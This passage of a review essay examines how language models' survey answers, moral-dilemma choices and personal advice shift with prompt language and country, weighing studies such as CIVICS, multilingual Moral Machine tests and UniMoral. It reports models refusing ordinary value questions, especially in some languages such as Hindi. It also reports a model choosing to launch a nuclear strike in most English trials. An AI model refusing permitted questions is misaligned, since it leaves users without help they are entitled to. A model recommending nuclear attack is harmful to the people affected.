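In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari and colleagues gave GPT models the World Values Survey (WVS) and several psychological tests. The models' answers were closest to those of Western English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to Pourdavood's summary in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?* (2026). *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found the same for five GPT models on ten WVS questions. Telling the models to answer as a person from a named country brought their answers closer to that country's survey results for 71% to 81% of countries. All the prompts were in English, which the paper warns may have affected the results.

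Durmus and colleagues combined questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center in a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA, and translated some of them into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Asking a model to answer as someone from a given country moved its answers much closer to those of people there than asking in their language did. Later studies have repeated this comparison with more models and better translations.

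### Statements from national debates

*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) collects 699 statements that governments, news agencies, political parties and campaign groups published in their own languages, whereas survey organisations write general questions that can be asked everywhere. Native or near-native speakers on the team chose the statements by hand, which are in German, Italian, French, Turkish and English. They concern immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy.

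The team first tested base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. It asked about each statement in three positive ways, such as "Do you agree with the following statement", and three negative ways, such as "Do you disagree with the following statement". A model counted as agreeing only if it assigned a higher probability to "yes" for most of the positive versions and to "no" for most of the negative ones. A model that answered yes to everything therefore counted as neutral. Neutral was the most common result, followed by agreement. Models disagreed most often in Italian and agreed most often in English, but the Italian statements came from Italian sources, so the difference may reflect what those statements proposed.

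The team then asked five chat models whether each statement was true and let them explain their answers. For statements not originally in English, the models answered both the original and an English translation. One of the five, Command-R, scored each answer from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement) or marked it as a refusal, so it also graded its own answers.

Command-R marked 351 refusals. The raw counts make LGBTQI rights look like the most sensitive topic, but that topic also has more statements than most. Dividing the refusals by the number of answers the team requested almost removes the difference between the four main topics:

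| Topic | Refusals | Answers requested | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 75 | 1,220 | 6.1% |
| LGBTQI rights | 110 | 1,870 | 5.9% |
| Disability rights | 64 | 1,100 | 5.8% |
| Social welfare | 99 | 1,905 | 5.2% |
| Surrogacy | 3 | 195 | 1.5% |

The choice of model mattered far more. Alibaba's Qwen produced 257 of the 351 refusals. Its most common explanation in English was a lack of access to real-time information, while Llama's was that it would not perpetuate something harmful. So a refusal doesn't always mean that a model treats the topic as taboo.

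Refusals also varied with language. The models refused 29 times when the German statements were in German and 77 times when the same statements were in English. For the Italian statements, the counts were 23 in Italian and 52 in English. Because the content was the same, these differences are better evidence of a language effect than the contrast between Italian and English statements. But so many of the refusals came from Qwen that the differences may largely reflect that one model.

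When the models didn't refuse to answer, statements on immigration drew the most disagreement, while statements supporting LGBTQI rights were usually endorsed. The models differed most from each other on German and Turkish statements about immigration and Italian ones about LGBTQI rights. One statement, for example, was a demand by the far-right German party AfD to end the legal and social "privilege" of Turkish citizens in Germany. Llama called it true, Command-R called it false and Gemma called it inappropriate.

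Some disagreements had little to do with values. One statement was that a surrogate is the child's legal parent at birth. Command-R called it true and mentioned the United Kingdom, while Mistral replied that it wasn't true everywhere. Both answers are reasonable, and they differ because the models made different assumptions about where the user was.

### Noise that looks like culture

A difference between a model's answers in two languages means little if reordering the options changes its answers just as much. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation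 between the 15 countries compared.

That benchmark makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The questions had four options, so a one-step change moves a model's answer by 0.33, almost three times the benchmark. A country's figure can move by much less because it averages many people's answers. Even so, a researcher who tries only one format can't tell whether a one-step difference between English and Turkish comes from the language or the format.

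Khan and colleagues found similar instability in a task closer to real work. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, and the five models judged the pairs. The models' preferences changed when they had to give an explanation before a rating. For some values, they also changed when the prompt called the model a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

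Forced choices can make a slight leaning look like a firm ranking, as with the Moral Machine. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 11 countries and a neutral option, and GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time. Without that option, it again favoured some countries.

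These experiments show why comparisons between languages need a control, but they don't show that differences between languages are noise, because none of them changed the language of the prompt. Suppose a model is undecided about a statement with five possible answers, which can appear in 120 orders. It agrees in 60 orders in English and 58 in Turkish. A researcher who uses a single order could easily record agreement in English and disagreement in Turkish, though the model's overall tendency is almost the same. If it agrees in 110 orders in English but only 15 in Turkish, most orders will show the difference. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to use the same set of formats in every language and check whether answers differ more between languages than within each one.

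### One speaker or many

In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) asked whether a model holds the same views in every language, like a polyglot, or different views in each, like a multitude of people who each speak one language. They used 24 questions from the European Values Study that professional survey teams had put to people in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. In each language, they combined all 120 orders of the answer options with letter or number labels and three ways of ending the prompt, for a total of 5,760 prompts per question across the eight languages.

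Labat and colleagues tested more than thirty models but kept only seven, because the rest answered too inconsistently to study further. Even the most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer to only 59% of a question's prompts on average. Choosing at random among five options would give 20%.

They then measured how much uncertainty about a model's answer disappears once the language is known:

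I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

R is the answer, sorted into agree, neutral or disagree, and L is the language. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a model always agreed in four languages and always disagreed in the other four, H(R) would be 1 bit. Knowing the language would remove all the uncertainty, so I(R; L) would also be 1 bit. If the model agreed half the time in every language, knowing the language wouldn't reduce the uncertainty, and I(R; L) would be 0.

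The seven models' averages ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 bits for language and from 0.21 to 0.26 bits for the order of the options. The labels and the end of the prompt hardly mattered, at about 0.03 bits or less. By this measure, order mattered more than language in four of the seven models.

Labat and colleagues conclude that language matters more than option order, because its measured effect is larger in all seven models once they adjust for there being 120 orders and only eight languages. Some adjustment is justified, because each order has only 48 answers, compared with 720 for each language, and answers in small groups look more alike by chance. But the size of the adjustment depends on the formula they chose. A cautious reading is that language and option order have effects of similar size, and that the language effect is real.

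How consistent the models' answers were across languages depended on the question. When asked whether employers should favour men over women when jobs are scarce, all seven models usually disagreed in all eight languages. They were almost as uniform in supporting taxes to prevent pollution and in agreeing that homosexual couples make equally good parents. Answers varied most by language on questions about work and family: whether people need a job to develop their talents, whether work should come before spare time, and whether people have a duty to have children or care for ailing parents. When asked whether work should come before spare time, Llama 3.1 70B most often agreed in two languages, was neutral in three and disagreed in three.

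An English-only study would therefore have described these models correctly on discrimination in hiring but not on work and leisure. All eight languages are European, so the result may not extend to Arabic or Hindi. Each question also had only one translation per language, so a difference between French and Czech could come from the translator's choice of words. Labat and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test paraphrases, which would help separate the effect of the language from that of the wording.

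Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that the official German version of a World Values Survey question about "casual sex" describes intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. The Arabic version describes sex outside marriage, so a model could apply the same standard in both languages and still give different answers.

### Ten models in eleven languages

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté covered a wider range of languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, Hindi, Japanese and Turkish. They gave ten models from American, European and Chinese developers 63 questions from the WVS and the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede that scores countries on six scales, including individualism. Native speakers checked the translations. The researchers used four kinds of prompt, ran each 12 times, and collected 332,640 answers.

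When the prompt gave no perspective, many models did not consistently answer as a human or as an AI. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure "very important" and sometimes "not at all important" on the grounds that an AI doesn't need it. The researchers therefore analysed only the prompts that told the model to answer as a human or as a person of a given nationality. The share of valid answers could also depend heavily on language. When told to answer as a human, GPT-4 gave a valid answer 91% of the time in English and 36% in Farsi. Comparing only the valid answers would hide that difference.

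Changing the language changed the models' answers about as much as naming a nationality in English did. On the WVS questions, the models' answers varied between languages almost as much on average as people's vary between countries, but often on different questions. The table shows the standard deviation divided by the mean:

| Question | People in different countries | Models in different languages |
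|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Is abortion justifiable? | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Is suicide justifiable? | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Is it important to know about science in daily life? | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The models consistently gave homosexuality high scores, and dividing by a high mean makes variation look smaller. This can't explain the whole gap, because if the models' scores were as spread out as people's, people's average would have to be below 1.7 on the ten-point scale to produce figures this far apart. So the models varied little on a question that divides countries sharply, and they varied more than people did on a question about science.

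Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also compared the models' scores in the eleven languages with the scores of the matching countries. Across Hofstede's six scales, the average correlation was only 0.10. Individualism had the highest average, 0.36, which rose to 0.78 when the prompts were in English and told the model to reply as, for instance, an American person. Using the local language as well brought no further improvement overall. Each correlation is based on about eleven countries, so the differences between scales may be partly chance, but the advantage of naming a nationality agrees with what Durmus and colleagues had found.

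The models' answers stayed closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whatever the prompt. People in these countries answer the WVS questions in similar ways, so a model that resembles one will tend to resemble the others. This makes it hard to call the models' values specifically American.

Rystrøm and colleagues got similarly mixed results with a more indirect method. They asked six models, in four languages, to imagine the answers of ten survey participants, without saying where the participants lived. In Dutch, five models gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of people in the Netherlands. Three models were closer to Americans in Danish, and none were in Portuguese. Among OpenAI models, those with better Dutch matched Dutch people's values less well. A model's consistency predicted its match with people better than its language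 skills did. A model that answers erratically will match every country badly, so a poor match with Denmark is not in itself a sign of American values.

### Claude and other recent models

Pourdavood asked Claude Sonnet 4, in English, the 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries disagree most. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with Germany's (0.86) and least with Libya's (0.28). The United States ranked 14th among 89 countries, at 0.77.

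On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude fell outside the range of all 90 national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Any person who picks the end of the scale would also fall outside that range, because a national average reaches 10 only if everyone in the country answers 10. Claude is more unusual in choosing the end of the scale on so many questions and in doing so almost every time.

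Pourdavood also turned each question into a request for advice. For example, Claude had to advise a parent whose 19-year-old son had just come out as gay, rather than rate homosexuality. Some versions began with a country label, such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". Claude itself then scored the position each reply implied, and a human coder closely agreed with its scores on a sample of 40. The label changed that position in only 25% of comparisons, and 60% of those changes were towards the named country's values, so the label had a very small effect. Only 3.5% of all replies left the matter to the user's own culture or values.

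These results don't contradict the effect of nationality in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's tests. Asking a model to answer as an Egyptian tests whether it can imitate Egyptians' answers, while telling it that the user is in Egypt tests whether it changes its advice as a result. A model could imitate Egyptians well and still give everyone the same advice, which some people would consider fair and others insensitive.

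Claude's answers were also steadier than Khan and colleagues' results might suggest. When Pourdavood removed the instruction to complete a survey, refusals rose from 15% to 44%, but Claude's answers to the 33 questions it answered both with and without the instruction correlated at 0.98. Pourdavood kept the original response scales, so this doesn't show whether reversing them would have changed the answers.

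Language still affected the answers of models that were among the newest in March 2026. In a small test that month, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and smaller models from the same two developers scored topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they were for society, 20 times in each of four languages. Scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion were generally lower in Arabic, and scores for religion were higher. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed less. In Hindi, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times. Translation may explain some of these differences, but the Arabic results suggest that the uniform answers about homosexuality in older models may not hold for every model and language.

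Personality questionnaires give similar results. Amidei, Ferreira De Sá and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*, found weak but statistically significant differences between GPT-4o's scores in different languages, and attributed some of them to the change of language rather than to translation. But psychologists validated such questionnaires on humans, and Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, question whether they apply to models at all. The same doubt applies to value questionnaires. A person's answers about family and work may reflect lasting priorities, while a model's may reflect what usually follows such questions in text.

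### What questionnaires can say about everyday use

The values a model states in a questionnaire may differ from those it shows when helping someone with a letter or a decision. People ask assistants for that kind of help, and rarely ask them to rate anything from 1 to 10. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* itself urges caution in applying survey answers to other uses.

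Some results are still close to real use. People ask assistants about abortion and immigration, and someone who gets a refusal in Hindi but not in English has received worse service, whatever the model's values are. CIVICS and Pourdavood's requests for advice resemble such conversations more than a survey scale does.

Questionnaires are also an easy way to find topics on which English-only testing is risky. If a model's answers about caring for parents change with the language in every question format, researchers have good reason to test it in several languages on related tasks, such as helping someone decide whether to take a job far from home. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that English-only testing is safe, because a model might support taxes to prevent pollution in all eight of Labat and colleagues' languages and still book the cheapest flight in some of them and the lowest-emission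 flight in others.

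## Moral dilemmas put to models in many languages

A model can approve of everything in a questionnaire, but in a dilemma it has to give up one thing for another, as assistants must in many real tasks. Researchers have put translated dilemmas to models in up to 107 languages. The models' choices usually change with the language, but rarely in ways that match differences between the people who speak those languages. Findings conflict on whether models serve English speakers best.

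### A driverless car in ten languages

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, gave twelve models the dilemmas from the Moral Machine, the website where people decided whom a driverless car should kill. They used the site's program to generate 6,500 scenarios (500 sessions of 13) and its translations into ten languages. Native speakers translated the instructions, which told the model that it was a self-driving car and must reply only "1" or "2". The instructions didn't ask for the right or least harmful choice, because that might have steered the answers. For each model and language, the researchers calculated the AMCEs of nine features, as Awad and colleagues had done for each country.

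Five of the twelve models gave too few usable answers to analyse. The three Llama 2 models refused every scenario, and the two larger Falcon models mostly did not reply with a digit as instructed. For the other seven, the share of sessions with a blocked or unusable answer averaged 38% in Arabic, 30% in Korean and 1% in English. Across all twelve models, it averaged 64% in Arabic and 42% in English.

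Whether an Arabic prompt worked depended mainly on the model, so the 38% figure doesn't describe a typical one. Falcon 7B and MPT 7B failed in every Arabic session and MPT 30B failed in 63% of them, whereas Gemini 1.0 Pro failed in 3% and GPT-3.5 and both Llama 3 models failed in none.

Falcon 7B and the two MPT models chose roughly at random in every language. The other four had preferences, some of them strange. Llama 3 70B tended to spare smaller groups over larger ones, pets over humans, and lower-status people over higher-status people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B also leaned towards saving fewer lives. Gemini favoured humans and people who were crossing legally. Its AMCEs were the closest to people's, with a typical error of 0.30.

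The typical error was 0.37 for Llama 3 8B, 0.39 for GPT-3.5 and 0.67 for Llama 3 70B. The three models that chose at random had errors of 0.32 to 0.34, so they were closer to people's preferences than three of the four models that had preferences. People's average preferences are moderate, and a model with no preferences is never very far from them.

Vida and colleagues compared cultures by assigning each language to the Western, Eastern or Southern cluster of countries from the human study. The models' choices varied by language. For example, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured law-abiding pedestrians in Spanish, and its tendency to save fewer people was weaker in the Eastern languages. But the languages did not cluster in any model the way countries did in the human study. Spanish, the only Southern language, never formed a separate cluster, perhaps because much of the Spanish training text comes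 from Spain.

All four models with preferences came closest to people in the Eastern cluster, not the Western one. This is only weak evidence that the models hold Eastern values, because people in that cluster had slightly milder preferences on average, which brings any model with mild preferences closer to them.

### The same car in 107 languages

For *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote 460 short English dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine and translated them with Google Translate, covering 107 languages including English. They presented the two options in both orders, which made 98,440 prompts. In each, the model had to choose which side the car should save. The researchers tested 19 models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

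They described each model by six preferences: how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of higher status over people of lower status. They then calculated a misalignment score, the distance between the model's six figures and people's:

MIS = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²]

Here m₁ to m₆ are the model's shares, from 0 to 1, and h₁ to h₆ are people's. The score is 0 if all six pairs match. Its maximum is √6, or about 2.45, which occurs if one share is 0 and the other is 1 in every pair.

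Suppose people spare women 60% of the time and the young 70% of the time. A model spares women 90% of the time and the young 30% of the time, and matches people on the other four preferences. Its score is:

√(0.30² + 0.40²) = 0.50

This model exaggerates people's preference for women and reverses their preference for the young. The score measures only the size of each gap between the model's preferences and people's, so it doesn't distinguish exaggeration from reversal.

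Only three models had an average score below 0.6 when languages were weighted by their number of speakers: Llama 3.1 70B (0.55), Llama 3 70B (0.56) and Llama 3 8B (0.57). GPT-3 scored 0.64, GPT-4 0.81 and GPT-4o mini 1.45, the worst result. Jin and colleagues attribute GPT-4o mini's score mainly to its making the same choice nearly every time. For instance, it always saved humans over pets, while people sometimes saved the pets. Many would think the model was right, and the researchers stress that the human answers describe what people chose and don't prescribe what a system should do.

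In this experiment, Llama 3 70B saved humans 94% of the time and the larger group 83% of the time, the reverse of what Vida and colleagues had found. The wording of Vida's prompt may explain the contradiction. It asked the model to choose between two scenarios, each describing the car running over somebody. If a model answered with the scenario containing the people to be saved, it would appear to have chosen to kill them. Vida's team didn't test this explanation, but they report that GPT-3.5 leaned towards saving more lives in an earlier English experiment by Kazuhiro Takemoto that worded its prompts differently. Llama's apparent preference for pets is therefore doubtful in any language.

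Jin and colleagues measured language sensitivity as the standard deviation of a model's preferences across languages. It ranged from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B. The figure combines six preferences, so it is more useful for ranking models than for judging how much any one preference varies between languages.

Some of this variation probably comes from wording. The team paraphrased the opening sentence in five ways and tested two Llama models in 14 languages. At least four of the five versions produced the same answer for 75.9% of the items. Answers to the remaining items varied more with the wording, even within a language. Swapping the order of the options mattered much less than in Arunasalam and colleagues' shopping tasks. All but one of the 19 models kept the same choice at least 94% of the time.

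The researchers sorted the languages into four clusters, grouping those in which Llama 3.1 70B showed similar preferences. In one cluster, which includes Dutch, Georgian, Tamil and Yoruba, the model gave more weight to the lives of animals. In another, which includes Hungarian, Thai and Zulu, it chose about evenly between fit and less fit people. The third cluster includes English, Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, and the fourth includes German, Spanish, Swahili and Latin.

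These clusters are more likely to reflect how each model handles particular languages or translations than what speakers value. If they reflected speakers' values, Dutch should probably be with German instead of Yoruba. The clusters should also be similar for every model, because people's values don't depend on which model a researcher tests. But for GPT-4, English was in the same cluster as Yoruba, and Spanish was in a small one with Cebuano, Latin and Tajik.

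Jin and colleagues also asked whether models match people less well in languages with fewer speakers. The correlations between misalignment and number of speakers ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, and none differed significantly from zero. For Llama 3.1 70B, the misalignment score was 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish.

The team concluded that high-resource languages had no clear advantage. But a language with many speakers isn't necessarily a high-resource one. Hindi has several times as many speakers as German but far less text online, so a correlation with the amount of training text might have been different.

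### Judgements collected in six languages

English had a large advantage in a test that used other kinds of dilemmas. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025; since revised to include models from 2026) tested 13 models that anyone can download, from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

The researchers used four datasets. They machine-translated three of these, two originally in English and one in Chinese, into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, needed no translation because its dilemmas and judgements were collected separately in each of the six languages. The researchers prompted the models to reason step by step and then choose, and compared the choices with the majority judgement.

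They report agreement as an F1 score. For each possible answer, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of that answer that are correct with the share of items with that answer that the model gets right. A score of 1 means complete agreement. If two answers are equally common, tossing a coin gives about 0.5. The table shows scores on UniMoral for two models as examples.

| Language | Average of 13 models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B |
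|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

The average gap between English and Hindi doesn't apply to every model. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B did about as well in Hindi as in English. The other eleven scored 0.35 or less in Hindi, and two of them scored only 0.13.

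Poor understanding alone can't explain those low scores, because a model that guessed at random would score about 0.5 if the labels were balanced. A model that gave the same answer to every item would score 0.33, or less if it kept choosing the rarer answer. Unusable replies would also lower the score if they counted as errors, and in one example from the paper a model gave no readable answer in Hindi. Many of the low scores may come from models that repeated one option or broke the answer format, and not from unusual moral views. The models would serve Hindi speakers poorly whatever the cause, but teaching them Indian values wouldn't fix repeated answers or broken formatting.

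This test uses only 194 UniMoral items per language, which is enough to establish a gap as large as the one between English and Hindi, but not to rank Spanish above Chinese. Some languages may also have harder items than others, because people supplied the dilemmas separately in each language.

The advantage of English nearly disappears on the dilemmas from China. Average scores were slightly above 0.5 for English and Russian prompts and slightly below 0.5 for Chinese ones. All three are close to chance, so these dilemmas are weak evidence of which language the models handle best.

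### Similar reasons, different verdicts

The models' explanations varied less than their choices. Farid and colleagues used an LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, to score how strongly each of ten ethical theories influenced Qwen3.5 27B's explanations. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, had the largest share in five languages, from 38% to 56%. In Hindi, deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, had the largest share, at 38%. The explanations followed much the same steps in every language, such as identifying the problem and applying a principle. A human expert checked 40 explanations, in English and Hindi only, and mostly agreed with the judge.

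Farid and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shared ideas about morality more than on the norms of each community. Their prompts may have contributed to this result, because several told the model which approach to take. One Hindi prompt, for example, described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics. Giving the same instructions in six languages would make the explanations more alike, however the model would have responded without them.

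Better support for the conclusion is that the moral values of the people who judged the UniMoral dilemmas only occasionally predicted the models' choices. For instance, how much people cared about preventing harm didn't significantly predict the choices in any of the six languages, though with so few items a weak link would be easy to miss.

The team also searched training text for the models' answers. This is possible for OLMo-2-32B because its developers published its training data. The tool OLMoTrace finds passages in an answer that appear word for word in that data. The researchers used it on more than 33,000 answers, most of them in English.

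About 3% of the text in the English answers matched training text. On UniMoral, the figure ranged from about 2% in Hindi to 4% in Russian. Nearly all the matching text was in the reasoning and explanations, with only about 1% in the decisions. Correct and incorrect answers contained equal amounts of it. This suggests that the model wasn't simply copying verdicts. But the researchers had set the tool to cap the density of matches at 5%, which limited these figures. The tool also can't detect text that shaped an answer without being repeated in it.

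The matching pages were mostly in the language of the answer (97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish, with even higher shares for the other three). But for Arabic and Hindi answers, most of the ten most frequent pages were in English. Many of the matching pages had little to do with ethics. Those that matched Chinese answers most often included commentary on video games and an essay-writing service's article on executives' self-interest.

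Farid and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a page influenced the model's judgement. OLMo-2 was trained mainly on English text and was one of the two models that scored 0.13 in Hindi on UniMoral. It is therefore a poor guide to how a model that works well in Hindi learned to judge dilemmas.

### Do models serve English speakers best?

Jin and colleagues compared how often models and people made each kind of choice, and found that English had no special advantage. Farid and colleagues found that English had a large advantage, but they checked whether a model chose the majority's answer to each dilemma. Both findings can be right because the studies used different measures.

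Suppose that in every dilemma 70% of people choose the same action. Three models would score as follows:

| What the model does | Distance from people's 70% | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the majority's action | 0.30 | 100% |
| Chooses it at random 70% of the time | 0 | 70% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.20 | 50% |

Suppose a model always chooses the majority's action in English but understands so little Hindi that it effectively chooses at random. By Jin's measure it would serve Hindi speakers better than English speakers, and by Farid's it would serve them much worse. Nobody has shown that this happened in Jin's experiment, but Vida's study illustrates the danger, since its random models came closer to people than most of the models with preferences did.

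The near-zero correlation in Jin's study therefore gives a Hindi speaker little assurance of getting sensible advice. Farid's measure has a different weakness. In the example, 30% of people disagree with every majority answer, and a model with a perfect score would never give their answer. A high score in English shows that a model can predict what most people in the English dataset thought, but not that it reflects the range of views among English speakers.

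The tests also differ in their dilemmas. Jin's are short and follow a template, while Farid's are more varied and required the models to reason before answering. Jin's team looked for a trend across 107 languages, whereas Farid's compared English with five others, so poor results in a few languages would affect Farid's conclusion more.

### Translations, countries and forced choices

Jin and colleagues checked Google's translations by paying online workers to rate them, and received 169 responses covering 44 languages. Translations into most of these languages scored at least 3 out of 5, but those into Amharic, Polish, Albanian and Latin scored 2.5 or less. The Polish score came from one person, so it may reflect the rater more than the translation. The workers didn't rate the other 63 languages, although the team checked some major languages by hand and used software to compare the original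 English with the translations after they were translated back into English.

However, translation can't explain every difference. Vida's team used the wording that human participants had seen, and UniMoral's dilemmas needed no translation, yet in both cases the results varied with the language.

Matching languages to people is hard. Vida and colleagues assigned each language to the cluster that contained most of the countries where it is official. English therefore counted as Western, although it is also official in India and Pakistan, which are in the Eastern cluster. Portuguese counted as Western too, partly because Angola and Brazil are in that cluster. For their country-level results, Jin and colleagues assigned Rwanda to English alone, though most Rwandans speak Kinyarwanda.

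The human data have a related problem. Jin's team could prompt a model in Georgian or Zulu, but the participants from Georgia and South Africa had read the dilemmas in one of the website's ten languages. Differences between the model's answers and theirs might partly reflect who in those countries could use the site.

Few users will ask an assistant whom a car should hit. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such dilemmas narrow and unrealistic, and that choices between two options oversimplify moral judgement. As with questionnaires, a model's choices in these dilemmas may not match what it does in everyday tasks.

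Other tests use dilemmas closer to daily life. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), a model plays a companion robot in a home shared by several generations. Two family members want emotional support, but the robot has time for only one ten-minute session before it shuts down for maintenance. One version is in English and set in the United States, while another is in Japanese and set in Japan. A difference in the model's answers could come from either the language or the country label, so separating the two would also require an English version set in Japan.

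Researchers can also avoid forcing a choice. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) presents a model with everyday value conflicts in Chinese and English. The model reads one possible action, rates from 0 to 4 how much it resembles its own choice, and must give a reason. A score of 2 lets the model express uncertainty, which neither Moral Machine experiment allowed.

### Newer models

The Moral Machine results for language models are out of date. The models that Vida's and Jin's teams tested date from 2024 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a repeat in many languages on the leading models of 2026. Farid's revised study includes 2026 models, but none with more than 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

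Research on other dilemmas suggests that language still affects the judgments of some later models. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on personal conflicts from Reddit and a Chinese collection. In one conflict, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents when it read and reasoned in English but supported them when it did both in Chinese.

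Most of the models were more lenient in Chinese, and the average difference was probably between 1 and 11 percentage points. Changing the language changed at most 16% of GLM-4.6's verdicts and at most 37% of Ernie 4.5's, with the other models in between. Yet the relative weight the models gave to considerations such as harm and loyalty stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between language conditions. The researchers conclude that the models kept similar priorities but applied them more or less harshly depending on the language. The pattern held when they replaced the original translations, which language models had produced, with ones from Google Translate.

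The effect can be much larger when the stakes are higher. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asked nine models from six providers whether to launch a nuclear attack. When the case for a strike was contested, Claude Sonnet chose to launch 93% of the time in English but 17% of the time in Japanese. When the strike was unnecessary, the figures were 40% and 0%. Results from English alone would greatly overstate how often this model chose to launch in Japanese.

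Five of the other models showed no language effect, but they launched in nearly every condition. The same could happen with milder dilemmas. A model that always picks one option would look consistent across languages even if language affected its choices in less extreme cases. Researchers therefore need dilemmas on which the model's choices vary in English before they can conclude that language makes no difference.

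## Advice and practical choices across languages and countries

People ask assistants whether to marry the person their family has picked, or how to stop a father-in-law from walking in unannounced. The language of the request and any country the user mentions are two obvious clues to the user's culture. An English-only audit can vary only the country, so it matters whether saying "I am from India" changes the advice in the same way that writing in Hindi does.

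### Ten dilemmas in four versions

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a family is already planning the user's marriage to someone suitable, but the user feels nothing for that person. In others, a husband expects his wife to give up her career, and an employee is certain a manager's decision is wrong.

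To separate the effects of language and country, Jeripity Venkata used English and the local language, each with and without a country label. Comparing labelled Hindi with labelled English shows the effect of the language, and comparing Hindi with and without the label shows the effect of the label.

The unlabelled English version served only as a baseline for the United States and produced 30 answers. The other three versions covered the remaining nine countries and brought the total to 840 answers.

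Two LLM judges scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a yardstick score for each country, based on World Values Survey answers. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the yardstick. The table shows the average scores, along with the yardsticks and gaps, which are calculated from the published figures.

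| Country | Local language, no label | Local language, label | English, label | Yardstick | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (local language: English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 | 2.05 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 2.76 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 2.50 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 | 3.24 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 | 2.22 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 | 3.51 | +0.7 |
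| United States | 4.23 | not tested | not tested | 3.58 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.34 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.52 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 | 4.11 | −0.4 |

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models' answers lean too far toward individualism, most of all in countries where people are furthest from Western individualism. Nigeria has the largest gap (+1.85). Japan has the only negative gap (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. Both conclusions depend on the benchmark used to measure the gaps.

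### A yardstick from the wrong questions

Each dilemma is measured against a single survey question. The World Values Survey (2023) list of questions shows that four of the five are not about what Jeripity Venkata's labels suggest.

| Dilemmas | Label in the study | Subject of the question with that number |
|---|---|---|
| Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
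| Wife's career | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
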